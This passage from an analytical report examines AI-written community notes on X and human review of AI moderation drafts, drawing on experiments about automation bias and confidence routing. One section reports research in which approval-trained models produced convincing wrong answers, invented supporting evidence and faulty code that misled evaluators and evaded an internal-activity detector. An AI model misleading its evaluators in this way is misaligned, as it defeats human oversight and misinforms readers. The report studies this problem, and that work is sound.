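| **Shown** | Readers are misinformed | Correct | Clutter |
| **Rejected** | Correct | Readers lose a correction | Correct |
| **Undecided** | Hidden from most users, but raters can see it | Readers get no correction | Little harm |

In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were undecided (the bottom row). R Street classed 7,040 of the undecided AI notes as having too few ratings. That leaves about 15,500, which X's polarisation filter presumably held back because their early ratings split along political lines. If so, disagreement stops about twice as many AI notes as a lack of ratings does. But some of that disagreement may be only a few votes, since many undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings.

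### An experiment on convincing wrong answers

In 2024 Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used models with about seven billion parameters, small for the time, and two tasks with known right answers.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

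In the second task, a model wrote short Python programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and compared outputs from before and after training. The evaluators did not know which version they were judging.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
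|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

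The evaluators tried just as hard with the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The untrained model's explanations sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model's explanations were consistent and contained more plausible invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

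Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The set-up did make people easy to mislead. The evaluators had about three minutes, and reading the passage at 240 words a minute would take about fifteen, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Even before training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

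Another weakness of the programming result is that its reward used no human ratings. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues saw that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. But it also meant that they built the evaluators' blind spot into the reward themselves. The reading task is better evidence that the effect can arise from ordinary preference data. Neither task measures how large the effect is in the much stronger models that write notes in 2026.

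### What carries over to community notes

Raters on X probably have even less time per item. R Street assumes a minute and a half for each rating, half the time readers had in the experiment. Those readers also earned more for a correct judgment ($3) than for a wrong one ($1.50), whereas X's raters are unpaid volunteers.

A note is easier to judge in other ways. Those by Li and Bakker's bot averaged 36 words, and every AI note must link to a source. A rater can open the link, search elsewhere or skip the note. Approval is also much harder to get. X shows only a small share of notes, while evaluators in the experiment approved an answer whenever their confidence in it was above 50%.

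Having many raters protects against errors only if most of them can see the error. If each rater is more likely than not to be fooled, adding raters makes the result worse. With the general reward, the chance that one evaluator approved a wrong answer rose from 46.7% before training to 70.2% after it. If eleven such evaluators voted independently, a majority would approve the wrong answer 41% of the time before training and 92% of the time after it.

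X uses a bridging algorithm instead of a simple majority, which protects against errors that appeal to one political side. The algorithm can't do much about a wrong date or a misread table that looks equally plausible to both sides. The few raters who know the subject or open the source are the most likely to catch such a mistake, but they have no veto.

Li and colleagues warned of this danger, which they called "helpfulness hacking". They proposed having models debate each other to help raters find flaws, but Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such aids on errors that were actually misleading. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model trained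 on approval.

The experiment with a correctness reward suggests that rewarding the model for accuracy would be a more direct remedy. Few notes have a verified answer to score them against, but a developer could have professionals check a sample of drafts and include their verdicts in the reward. Developers could also check each draft against its sources before anyone rates it. X's Screenshot Rejector does some of this, but Miller and colleagues don't report how many false or true notes it stops.

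### Errors that raters stopped

Raters do catch some errors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes two AI notes that raters voted down. One dated an incident involving US immigration officers to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and the other called Donald Trump a private citizen.

These false notes were very easy to judge. The mistake was in the text itself and every rater already knew who was president, so nobody had to open a link. The cases show that raters don't automatically approve AI notes, but we can learn little from them about mistakes that take research to find.

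One such mistake concerned aerial footage that the television channel MSNBC broadcast on 18 October 2025, showing a large crowd on Boston Common at one of the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the most prolific contributors to Community Notes, drafted a note claiming that the video came from a 2017 protest.

The footage was real. PolitiFact (2025) confirmed from a television archive that it had aired that morning, and found that four Boston-area stations had shown similar views that day. Thompson (2025), in *Fact Check* for the site Lead Stories, compared landmarks and found that the 2017 protest took place in a different part of the Common.

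Raters never approved the draft, but contributors have to see a note to rate it, and someone took a screenshot. By the next day the screenshot was circulating as proof that MSNBC had faked the crowd, even though a label in the image read "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that later disappeared from his account, and some replies from Grok repeated it too. CJR reports that the bot eventually corrected itself, using a screenshot of its own mistaken note.

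In X's records, this is an undecided note that was never shown, so a count of the false notes shown would miss it. Better or faster raters might have limited the damage, but only a check before the rating stage could have prevented it, because the draft leaked from that stage.

The draft also linked to respectable sources (Wikipedia, Reuters and *USA Today*), but none of them established that the video was from 2017. This qualifies one of the more encouraging findings about AI notes. Li and Bakker compared the websites cited by their bot and by human writers, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news sites. The bot's sources scored 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting and the human writers' scored 3.21. The service rated only 58% of the bot's links and 38% of the human ones, but a second set of ratings gave the same ranking.

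This fits with raters crediting AI notes with good sources more often than they do human notes. But a reputable website is evidence of accuracy only if the cited page supports the note. A rater who recognised the name Reuters and didn't click the link could have credited the No Kings draft with good sources too.

### Sixty notes and no correction

The Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 shows the opposite failure. Posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 ballots had contained no votes for Spencer Pratt, the main conservative candidate. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traces the rumour to the Associated Press's automated feed, which updated one group of candidates sixty seconds before the group that included Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Pratt had gained 21,870 votes across both, more than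 either of his two main rivals.

The county's records were public, and the US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, reviewed them and called the rumour false. Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the rumour, but X showed none of them.

The notes got plenty of ratings, so a shortage was not the reason. An outside tool that separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones classed nearly all of them as deadlocked. DiResta concludes that a political faction with a strong reason to believe a claim can effectively block its correction. This conclusion fits how the bridging algorithm works.

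AI bots wrote 13 of the notes without human help, and these failed like the rest. At first, X's collaborative AI feature wrongly confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had displayed, and drafted a note on the original viral post that supported the rumour. Later versions were accurate, but raters did not approve any version.

X showed none of the 60 notes about the rumour, including the eight that argued it was true. The system would therefore score perfectly on a measure that counts only the false notes shown, even though 25 million views went without a correction.

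This is a single case, and DiResta picked it because the system had failed. The data end on 10 June, about a week after the rumour began, so a note could have passed later, but by then most people would have seen the posts. It is unknown how often true notes deadlock on subjects like this. DiResta thinks the system works very well on scams, miracle cures and videos taken out of context, where no party has a stake in the answer.

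### The accuracy of notes before AI writers

The most reassuring figure about accuracy comes from Allen and colleagues' 2024 JAMA study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, assessed a random sample of 205 notes from the year after December 2022. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, 97% of the notes were accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. The reviewers agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before they settled their differences. They judged that 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources and 44% cited moderately credible ones.

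This is evidence that volunteers can produce accurate notes on a contested subject. But the sample predates X's first AI writer by almost two years and covers only one topic, on which good sources are plentiful. Because the 0.5% is one note out of 205, the true share of inaccurate notes could plausibly have been as high as about 2.7%.

The figure also can't tell us how much the raters contributed. CIDRAP's summary doesn't specify whether the sample was limited to notes that X had shown. Even if it was, we would need to know how accurate the other notes were. Suppose that X shows 100 of 1,000 notes and that 97 of the 100 are accurate:

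| Accuracy of the 900 notes not shown | Accurate notes that X shows | Inaccurate notes that X shows |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| 70% | 13.3% | 1.1% |

In both rows, 97% of the notes shown to readers are accurate. In the first row, raters barely distinguish true notes from false ones, and the shown notes are accurate because nearly all the notes written are. In the second, an accurate note is about twelve times as likely to appear as an inaccurate one. If a new bot writes many more false notes, raters like those in the second row will stop most of them, but raters like those in the first will let a good share through.

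### The audit that is missing

Nobody appears to have published an expert audit of the AI-written notes that raters have approved. By May 2026, such notes made up more than half of the notes X showed, according to Indicator's count.

The existing tests fall short. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which experts evaluated a fact-checking model, but outside X's live system. *GitSearch* (2026), by Singh, Jaidka and Kan, uses a model to score AI notes partly on whether their facts agree with a human note that raters had already found helpful. This measure rewards AI notes for repeating mistakes in the human note and penalizes them for correcting those mistakes.

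Raters' complaints can't substitute for checking accuracy either. Li and Bakker found that raters tagged AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often. But a rater has to notice an error to tag it, so notes that are wrong but convincing would go untagged.

A useful audit would draw random samples of shown, rejected and undecided notes by both AI and human writers. It would record each note's status as of a set date, because X often withdraws notes after displaying them. It would also treat notes deleted by the Community Writer during voting as a separate group, since otherwise some of the Community Writer's failures would be missing from the comparison.

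Experts would see the post and the note, but not the ratings, the status or the label that marks a note as AI-written. They might still guess from the style whether an AI wrote it, since Li and Bakker's AI notes were longer and harder to read than human ones. The audit should therefore record their guesses. For each note, the experts would judge separately whether its statements are true, whether the cited pages support them and whether the post needed a correction. They should also record what a careful writer could have known at the time. For example, the first collaborative note in Los Angeles was wrong, but it matched what news sites had briefly displayed.

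People would dispute the choice of experts. Each note should have at least two reviewers, and on political subjects they should come from different sides. Publishing the reviewers' evidence with every verdict would let critics check the reasoning.

Such an audit would need a larger sample than the vaccine study. If 1% of shown human notes and 3% of shown AI notes are false, it would take about 765 notes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two reviewers per note, an hour per review and the $55 an hour that R Street uses for professional fact-checking, checking the shown notes would cost about $170,000. Checking rejected and undecided notes would add to the cost, but smaller samples of these might be enough for a first estimate, because errors should be more common in them.

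## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors or adopt them?

X needs ratings from about ten people before it shows a note, but on many platforms a single moderator decides whether a proposed removal takes effect. If that moderator adopts the model's mistake, nobody else may look at it. Platforms rarely know how often this happens, because they would first need the right answer for every post. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing some drafts they know are wrong, mixing them with correct ones, and counting how many of each kind people accept.

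### Why a suggestion changes the judgment

When a reported post quotes a slur and a draft proposing removal is already on the screen, the reviewer only has to decide whether the draft looks acceptable, whereas without it they would have to work out what the post means. This usually leads to what psychologists call *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a first answer, especially a plausible one. Automation bias is a similar tendency that appears when the answer comes from a machine.

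Beck and colleagues take their account of the causes from survey research, where staff often check codes that someone else has already given to people's answers. It offers four reasons why a checker might accept too much:

- Accepting usually takes less effort than overturning.
- A few good drafts at the start can persuade a reviewer that the model is reliable.
- People who like or trust the source question it less.
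- People expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume that an odd answer has a reason behind it.

The remedy depends on the cause. A platform should redesign the form that reviewers fill in if the main problem is effort, and think harder about whom it hires if the main problem is trust.

### An experiment with company emissions

Beck and colleagues tested the first three causes on 2,784 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for a particular year and type of emission, labelled as an AI's suggestion, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves, modelling the errors on the kinds of mistake language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right figures.

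Everyone saw the same three tables first and then the other seven in random order. Of those seven suggestions, four were wrong and three were right, and only these seven counted towards the results. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
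- Half the participants learned before starting that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95.

Having to type a figure made people less willing to overturn a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. Raw accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, a statistically significant difference. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' backgrounds, attitudes to AI and time spent, but people who had to type a figure still made fewer corrections.

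This is a clear example of an error shift, and it comes from a randomised experiment. One small change to a form altered which mistakes people made without making them less accurate overall. Let $\Delta_u$ be the rise in undercorrection and $\Delta_o$ the fall in overcorrection. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, the change in accuracy is

$$\frac{3\Delta_o - 4\Delta_u}{7}$$

If undercorrection rose by 4 points and overcorrection fell by 10, accuracy would rise by 2 points. In a moderation queue where only one draft in ten is wrong, the same changes would raise accuracy by 8.6 points, because far more of the drafts are right and could be wrongly changed. If the drafts all propose removal, accepting more of them would reduce missed violations, but more users would lose posts that broke no rule.

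In their abstract, Beck and colleagues warn that the extra work reduced engagement and made people accept more incorrect suggestions. That is true, but the abstract omits that overcorrection also fell and accuracy did not suffer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes effort. If a platform dropped the extra step because of such a summary, its reviewers might overturn more drafts and make just as many mistakes.

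Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the drafts and another correct those the first group rejects. A platform could also ask reviewers for a short reason whether they accept or overturn a draft, which would remove the imbalance but slow every decision.

### Which errors people caught

Participants caught 82% of the suggestions with a spelling error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those that gave a real figure from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct suggestion took specialist knowledge to recognise, and only 21% of participants accepted it. There were only ten tables, so each percentage is based on very few examples.

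Still, the pattern is a problem for moderation, where the hard errors are mostly of the last kind. A draft that wrongly labels a quoted slur as an attack may contain no visible slip. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know that the rule exempts people who repeat abuse to condemn it, and then see that the exemption applies.

More effort would probably not have solved this. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so most don't seem to have noticed anything that made them slow down. In the regression, people who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors but also overturned more right suggestions. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, or participants may already have been trying as hard as they could. Beck and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, partly because some participants wrote to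 them about how motivated they were.

First impressions didn't matter much either. People whose first three suggestions were wrong treated the next seven about the same way as people whose first three were right.

Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views overturned more suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers who check their own systems probably view AI favourably, like the participants who accepted more of the wrong suggestions.

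This doesn't show that a platform should hire sceptics. More than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong, which gave sceptical reviewers an advantage. The review formula implies that if only one draft in fifty were wrong, a habit of overturning drafts could easily do more harm than good. Attitudes also weren't randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy.

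The task also differed from moderation. Its answers were objective, the participants were not professionals, and each judged only ten items, too few for boredom to set in. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

### Labels that move towards the model

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included people who saw no machine suggestions. Its 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations. Most read extracts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes each extract contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or pressure from family. Five people judged each of 200 extracts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. The themes were subjective, and agreement between unaided annotators was low to medium.

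The suggested themes came from GPT-4. Some annotators saw them as a plain list, some saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and some saw them already highlighted on the form.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per extract | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
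| GPT-4's F1 score, with the annotators' labels as the reference | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions did not make the work faster, though some of the extra time may have gone to an additional question that asked annotators to rate the suggestions. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the task better. Knowing that the suggestions came from AI did not stop annotators from adopting them. Annotators agreed unanimously most often when the form already had the suggestions highlighted.

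The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who tests models. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and a model loses points both for adding wrong labels and for missing correct ones. GPT-4's answers had not changed, but its score rose by 0.32 only because the people who supplied the reference answers had seen GPT-4's answers first. The score for Llama, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

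GPT-4's suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the annotations. Unaided annotators found four extracts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. Annotators who saw the suggestions found 19, which would make data one of the leading motives in these conversations.

The new labels weren't necessarily worse, since unaided annotators may have overlooked themes that a suggestion could have brought to mind. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either did with the unaided annotators, which could mean that both models were more thorough or that they share a bias. In either case, the reviewed labels no longer provide an independent check on the model.

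### When reviewed drafts become the answer key

Platforms have good reason to reuse reviewers' verdicts, since they already have millions of them and new labels cost money. But if a platform uses those verdicts to test its models as well as to train them, a model's apparent error rate is just the share of its drafts that reviewers overturned.

In this invented example, the current model gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and reviewers overturn 2% of its right drafts. A second model, which never makes a mistake, then takes the same test:

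| Wrong drafts that reviewers catch | Apparent error rate of the current model | Apparent error rate of the flawless model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 9.8% |

The flawless model loses points wherever the reviewers were wrong. If reviewers catch fewer than half of the current model's errors, the test ranks the flawless model below the current one, regardless of the current model's error rate or how many correct drafts the reviewers overturn. The number in the middle column also makes the current model appear to improve as reviewers become less attentive, so a platform that tracked it might conclude that it needed fewer reviewers.

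Training on the same verdicts makes the problem worse. If reviewers accept most drafts that mistake quoted slurs for attacks, the next model learns the mistake more firmly, and the mistake counts as correct on the test because the answer key contains it too. Reviewers then see more such drafts and may come to consider them normal. Schroeder and colleagues measured only the inflated score and did not train another model on the adopted labels, so it is unknown how quickly errors would build up over several rounds.

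A platform can keep its test independent by setting aside a random sample of posts for people to judge without seeing the model's draft. The sample has to include posts that look easy, because the model and the reviewers are most likely to have missed the same thing in those posts.

### Judging before the draft appears

The same principle can apply to everyday review, with the reviewer committing to a verdict before seeing the draft. *AI Watchdog* (2026) surveys earlier research and reports that such designs, known as cognitive forcing, reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites work in which the forcing designs that best prevented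 over-reliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes an annotation project that used this order. Annotators read texts in several languages, looking for clues about the speaker, and saw the model's labels only after choosing their own. The model caught some clues they had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. An expert then settled cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, and these decisions became the reference. Labeling first protects annotators from anchoring on the model's answers, but a mistake that an annotator and the model made independently would not have reached the expert.

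The main drawback is that a reviewer who judges every post from scratch saves no time, and the draft becomes a second opinion. That may be worthwhile for appeals over disabled accounts, where a mistake is serious and the number of cases is manageable. It would be hard to justify for millions of routine spam decisions.

### Planted errors

Airport security staff sometimes see images of fake weapons among real luggage scans. Platforms could similarly insert known errors into the review queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch.

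The evidence that planting errors keeps reviewers alert is weak so far. In the emissions experiment, three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people better at catching later ones. But people learn nothing from errors they don't notice, so planted errors may work only if reviewers find out afterwards what they missed. Beck and colleagues recommend spreading planted errors through the task, but they did not test this in their experiment.

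Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement, because ordinary verdicts don't show what a reviewer overlooked. About 100 are enough to estimate one reviewer's catch rate to within 10 percentage points, but they must resemble the model's real mistakes. A person can be attentive enough to pass easy questions and still adopt nearly every plausible suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues gave each annotator two easy questions to check basic understanding. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not change significantly when annotators saw the model's suggestions, even though their labels moved a long way towards the model's.

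Reviewers' confidence does not reliably show whether they have caught a machine's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. They were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

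### Evidence instead of a verdict

A persuasive explanation can make a reviewer more likely to accept a wrong draft, especially when the model has learned from people's approval. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Highlighting a phrase in a short post might make checking that easy, but a page of reasoning about a disputed medical claim probably wouldn't.

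Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, tried to give reviewers only what an existing verdict had overlooked. If $Z$ is the existing verdict, $S$ is a set of observations about the text, and $A$ is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then the value of the observations is

$$V = A(Z, S) - A(Z)$$

An observation that only repeats the reason for the verdict adds nothing, so $V$ is zero. Guo and colleagues trained a language model to maximise $V$ and gave it no reward for observations that the text did not support.

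They then asked 232 people to judge conversations between a person and a chatbot and decide whether the last reply was toxic. Each participant judged 28 conversations, seven in each of four conditions. They always saw the conversation and an existing label, and in three conditions they also got some help:

| Help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Patterns found in the text, chosen without regard to the existing label | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
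| A bare "toxic" or "not toxic" from another model | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| Observations that the existing label had missed | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

A typical observation was that the reply promoted violence, with a short excerpt and one sentence of explanation. Such observations raised accuracy by 11 points, and the benefit did not fade during the session. But the gain varied widely between participants, and the fitted model implies that about one in six gained nothing or did worse.

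Surprisingly, people who saw the bare verdict did no better than people with no help. Guo and colleagues had trained the model behind it to predict the right answer directly, and in principle its verdict carried the most useful information of the three kinds of help. Participants apparently ignored a verdict that they should often have followed, which looks like the opposite of automation bias.

In this experiment, the existing label came from one demographic group of human annotators, and the "right" answer was the majority vote of all the annotators. The two matched 84.7% of the time in the dataset. If the conversations in the experiment were typical of the dataset, someone who accepted every label without reading anything would have been right far more often than participants in any of the four conditions. The result therefore shows that pointed evidence helps people more than a verdict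 alone does, but not that their review improved the labels. It also doesn't show how reviewers would treat a machine's draft, because the labels came from people.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used real machine drafts. Working mainly at Google DeepMind, they asked paid raters to check whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict, and the researchers varied how much of this each group of raters could see. The key results come from 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident:

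- Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, and on 61.5% of those it had got wrong.
- Raters who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3% and 64.0%. The first gain was statistically significant and the second was not, but at least the assistant's mistakes did no measurable harm.
- Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts scored 86% when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters.

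Hiding the assistant's verdict protected raters from its mistakes, but they also made less use of its correct answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. People relied more on a model's answers when they saw its explanation, but when they saw passages retrieved from the source, they relied on the answers less and tended to reject good ones.

The benefit of evidence may also be temporary. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had improved with practice, the quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate than working alone. A platform that tests its review screen on new staff could misjudge how well it will work a few months later.

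Some designs fall between a bare verdict and plain evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Asking people to solve smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers did not produce this imbalance.

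*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which is closer to moderation, tested AI help for users who report illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. One design, "evaluative AI", is meant to help people weigh the options instead of recommending one. People who used it made better decisions when the AI was wrong but were slower when the AI was right, and it did not reliably improve the reasons they gave in their reports. The paper therefore suggests using evaluative AI selectively.

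*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found that placing the evidence next to the AI's answer made people engage with sources much more than the usual link did. This may be the most practical finding for community notes. If X showed the relevant passage beside each note, raters could check the source without opening the link, provided that the software picked an excerpt that represented the source fairly.

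### Professional moderators

Most of these experiments used people with no special training, but Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, studied 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant phrases highlighted and labelled, for instance as the target of an attack.

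In each set, 80% of the posts broke the rules, and any explanation shown with them was correct. Another 10% also broke the rules, but any explanation was wrong. The last 10% were permitted posts, and any explanation wrongly presented them as violations. Some of these planted errors closely resembled the case of the quoted slur. One post repeated an insult to women and then told the speaker to shut up. The original annotation marked this disapproval, but the researchers deleted the mark so that the highlighting made the post look like an attack.

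Highlighted phrases saved the moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of their usual 18 seconds. The text of the rule saved them no time, and most said they looked at it only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on the permitted posts and the posts with wrong explanations. These professionals seem to have resisted misleading explanations better than the experiments with crowdworkers would suggest. Several criticised the explanations as inaccurate and stressed that a moderator still has to read the whole post for context.

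The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that professionals are immune to automation bias. Calabrese and colleagues compared different explanations, but they didn't compare decisions made with and without a proposed verdict. Nine in ten posts broke the rules in every condition, so even a moderator without an explanation had good reason to expect a violation. The moderators also knew they were being timed, and many found the posts unlike their usual work.

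Moderators' accuracy is also hard to measure. The reference labels came from crowdworkers, whereas platforms normally treat professionals' verdicts as the standard. Judged against the crowdworkers' labels, moderators' accuracy without explanations ranged from 73% to 92%, and some of that spread may reflect disagreement with the crowdworkers. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate ‘toxic’ online content* describes a study of real comments in which a platform's AI, its professional moderators and its users applied different thresholds to the same material.

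Evidence from other professions is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology professionals shifted their estimates towards an AI's predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate, and that time pressure made this worse. Moderators with full queues work under similar pressure. The study's more experienced participants relied on the AI less, which may also have led them to ignore good advice. By contrast, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people who checked court files with an AI's help caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its right answers than they lost by following its wrong ones. They checked each case against a set of requirements, which probably makes errors easier to find than when the meaning of a post is in dispute.

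In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had fifty people judge real conflicts between merchants and customers on Dianping, a Chinese review site. The study compared people working alone with people who saw suggestions they believed an AI had written. The researchers had in fact based the suggestions on real moderators' judgments, so the advice was good. People working alone showed five kinds of bias in favour of the merchant, usually the more powerful side. The suggestions weakened or removed most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. Even good advice changed which customers were judged unfairly, and a platform that measured only the average bias would not have noticed.

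## When does a human reviewer add accuracy to a stronger model?

If reviewers tend to adopt a model's errors after seeing its draft, a platform may gain more by choosing carefully which cases they review. This choice matters most when the model is more accurate than the reviewers on average, because a person who reviews everything will make many correct drafts wrong.

Which of the two is better depends on the date of the comparison. In a 2025 test by Zefr, a company that classifies online content for advertisers, people outscored the models of the time. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, ran a newer test on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. They labelled the posts themselves and compared several models with Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software and human moderators. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1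 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky. Working back from the published scores gives roughly these counts:

| | Harmful posts caught | Harmful posts missed | Permitted posts flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The F1 score almost tripled, but the number of errors stayed the same, so this is an error shift. GPT-5.6 caught 14 harmful posts and wrongly flagged 31. These counts are small, and Bluesky's moderators probably never looked at most of the posts. The test therefore measures what a whole system misses, and is weak evidence of how well a person judges a post that reaches them.

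### Routing by confidence

*Routing* means sending some drafts to people and letting the model decide the rest. Platforms usually route by the model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1. That number can come from the probability the model assigns to its answer, the confidence it expresses in words, or how often repeated runs produce the same answer.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the model is confident about 800 and gets 98% of those right. It gets 65% of the other 200 right. A person is 80% accurate on all 1,000.

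| | Right on the 800 confident cases | Right on the 200 others | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 784 | 130 | 914 |
| Person alone | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Model on the 800, person on the 200 | 784 | 160 | 944 |

The person is much less accurate than the model overall but still adds 30 right decisions. If $s$ is the share of cases that go to people, and $h$ and $m$ are the person's and the model's accuracy on those cases, routing changes overall accuracy by

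$$s\,(h - m)$$

Here that is $0.2 \times (0.80 - 0.65)$, or 3 percentage points. The person's accuracy on the other 800 cases makes no difference.

In the example, the person is as accurate on the model's hard cases as on the rest, but people often find those cases harder too. Suppose the person is instead 84% accurate on the 800 other cases and 64% accurate on the 200 hard ones. They would still get 800 right in total, but routing would give 912 right decisions, two fewer than the model alone.

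Even successful routing creates new errors. In the original example, suppose the person judges without seeing the draft and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's. They correct 56 of the model's 70 errors on the uncertain cases but get wrong 26 cases that the model had right. Total errors fall from 86 to 56, but nearly half of those 56 affect users whom the model would have treated correctly.

### What a confidence score has to do

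A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. To route cases to reviewers, a platform also needs the model's confidence to be lower on wrong decisions than on right ones. A model that reports 65% confidence on every case and is right 65% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a platform can't use its score to choose which cases to send to people.

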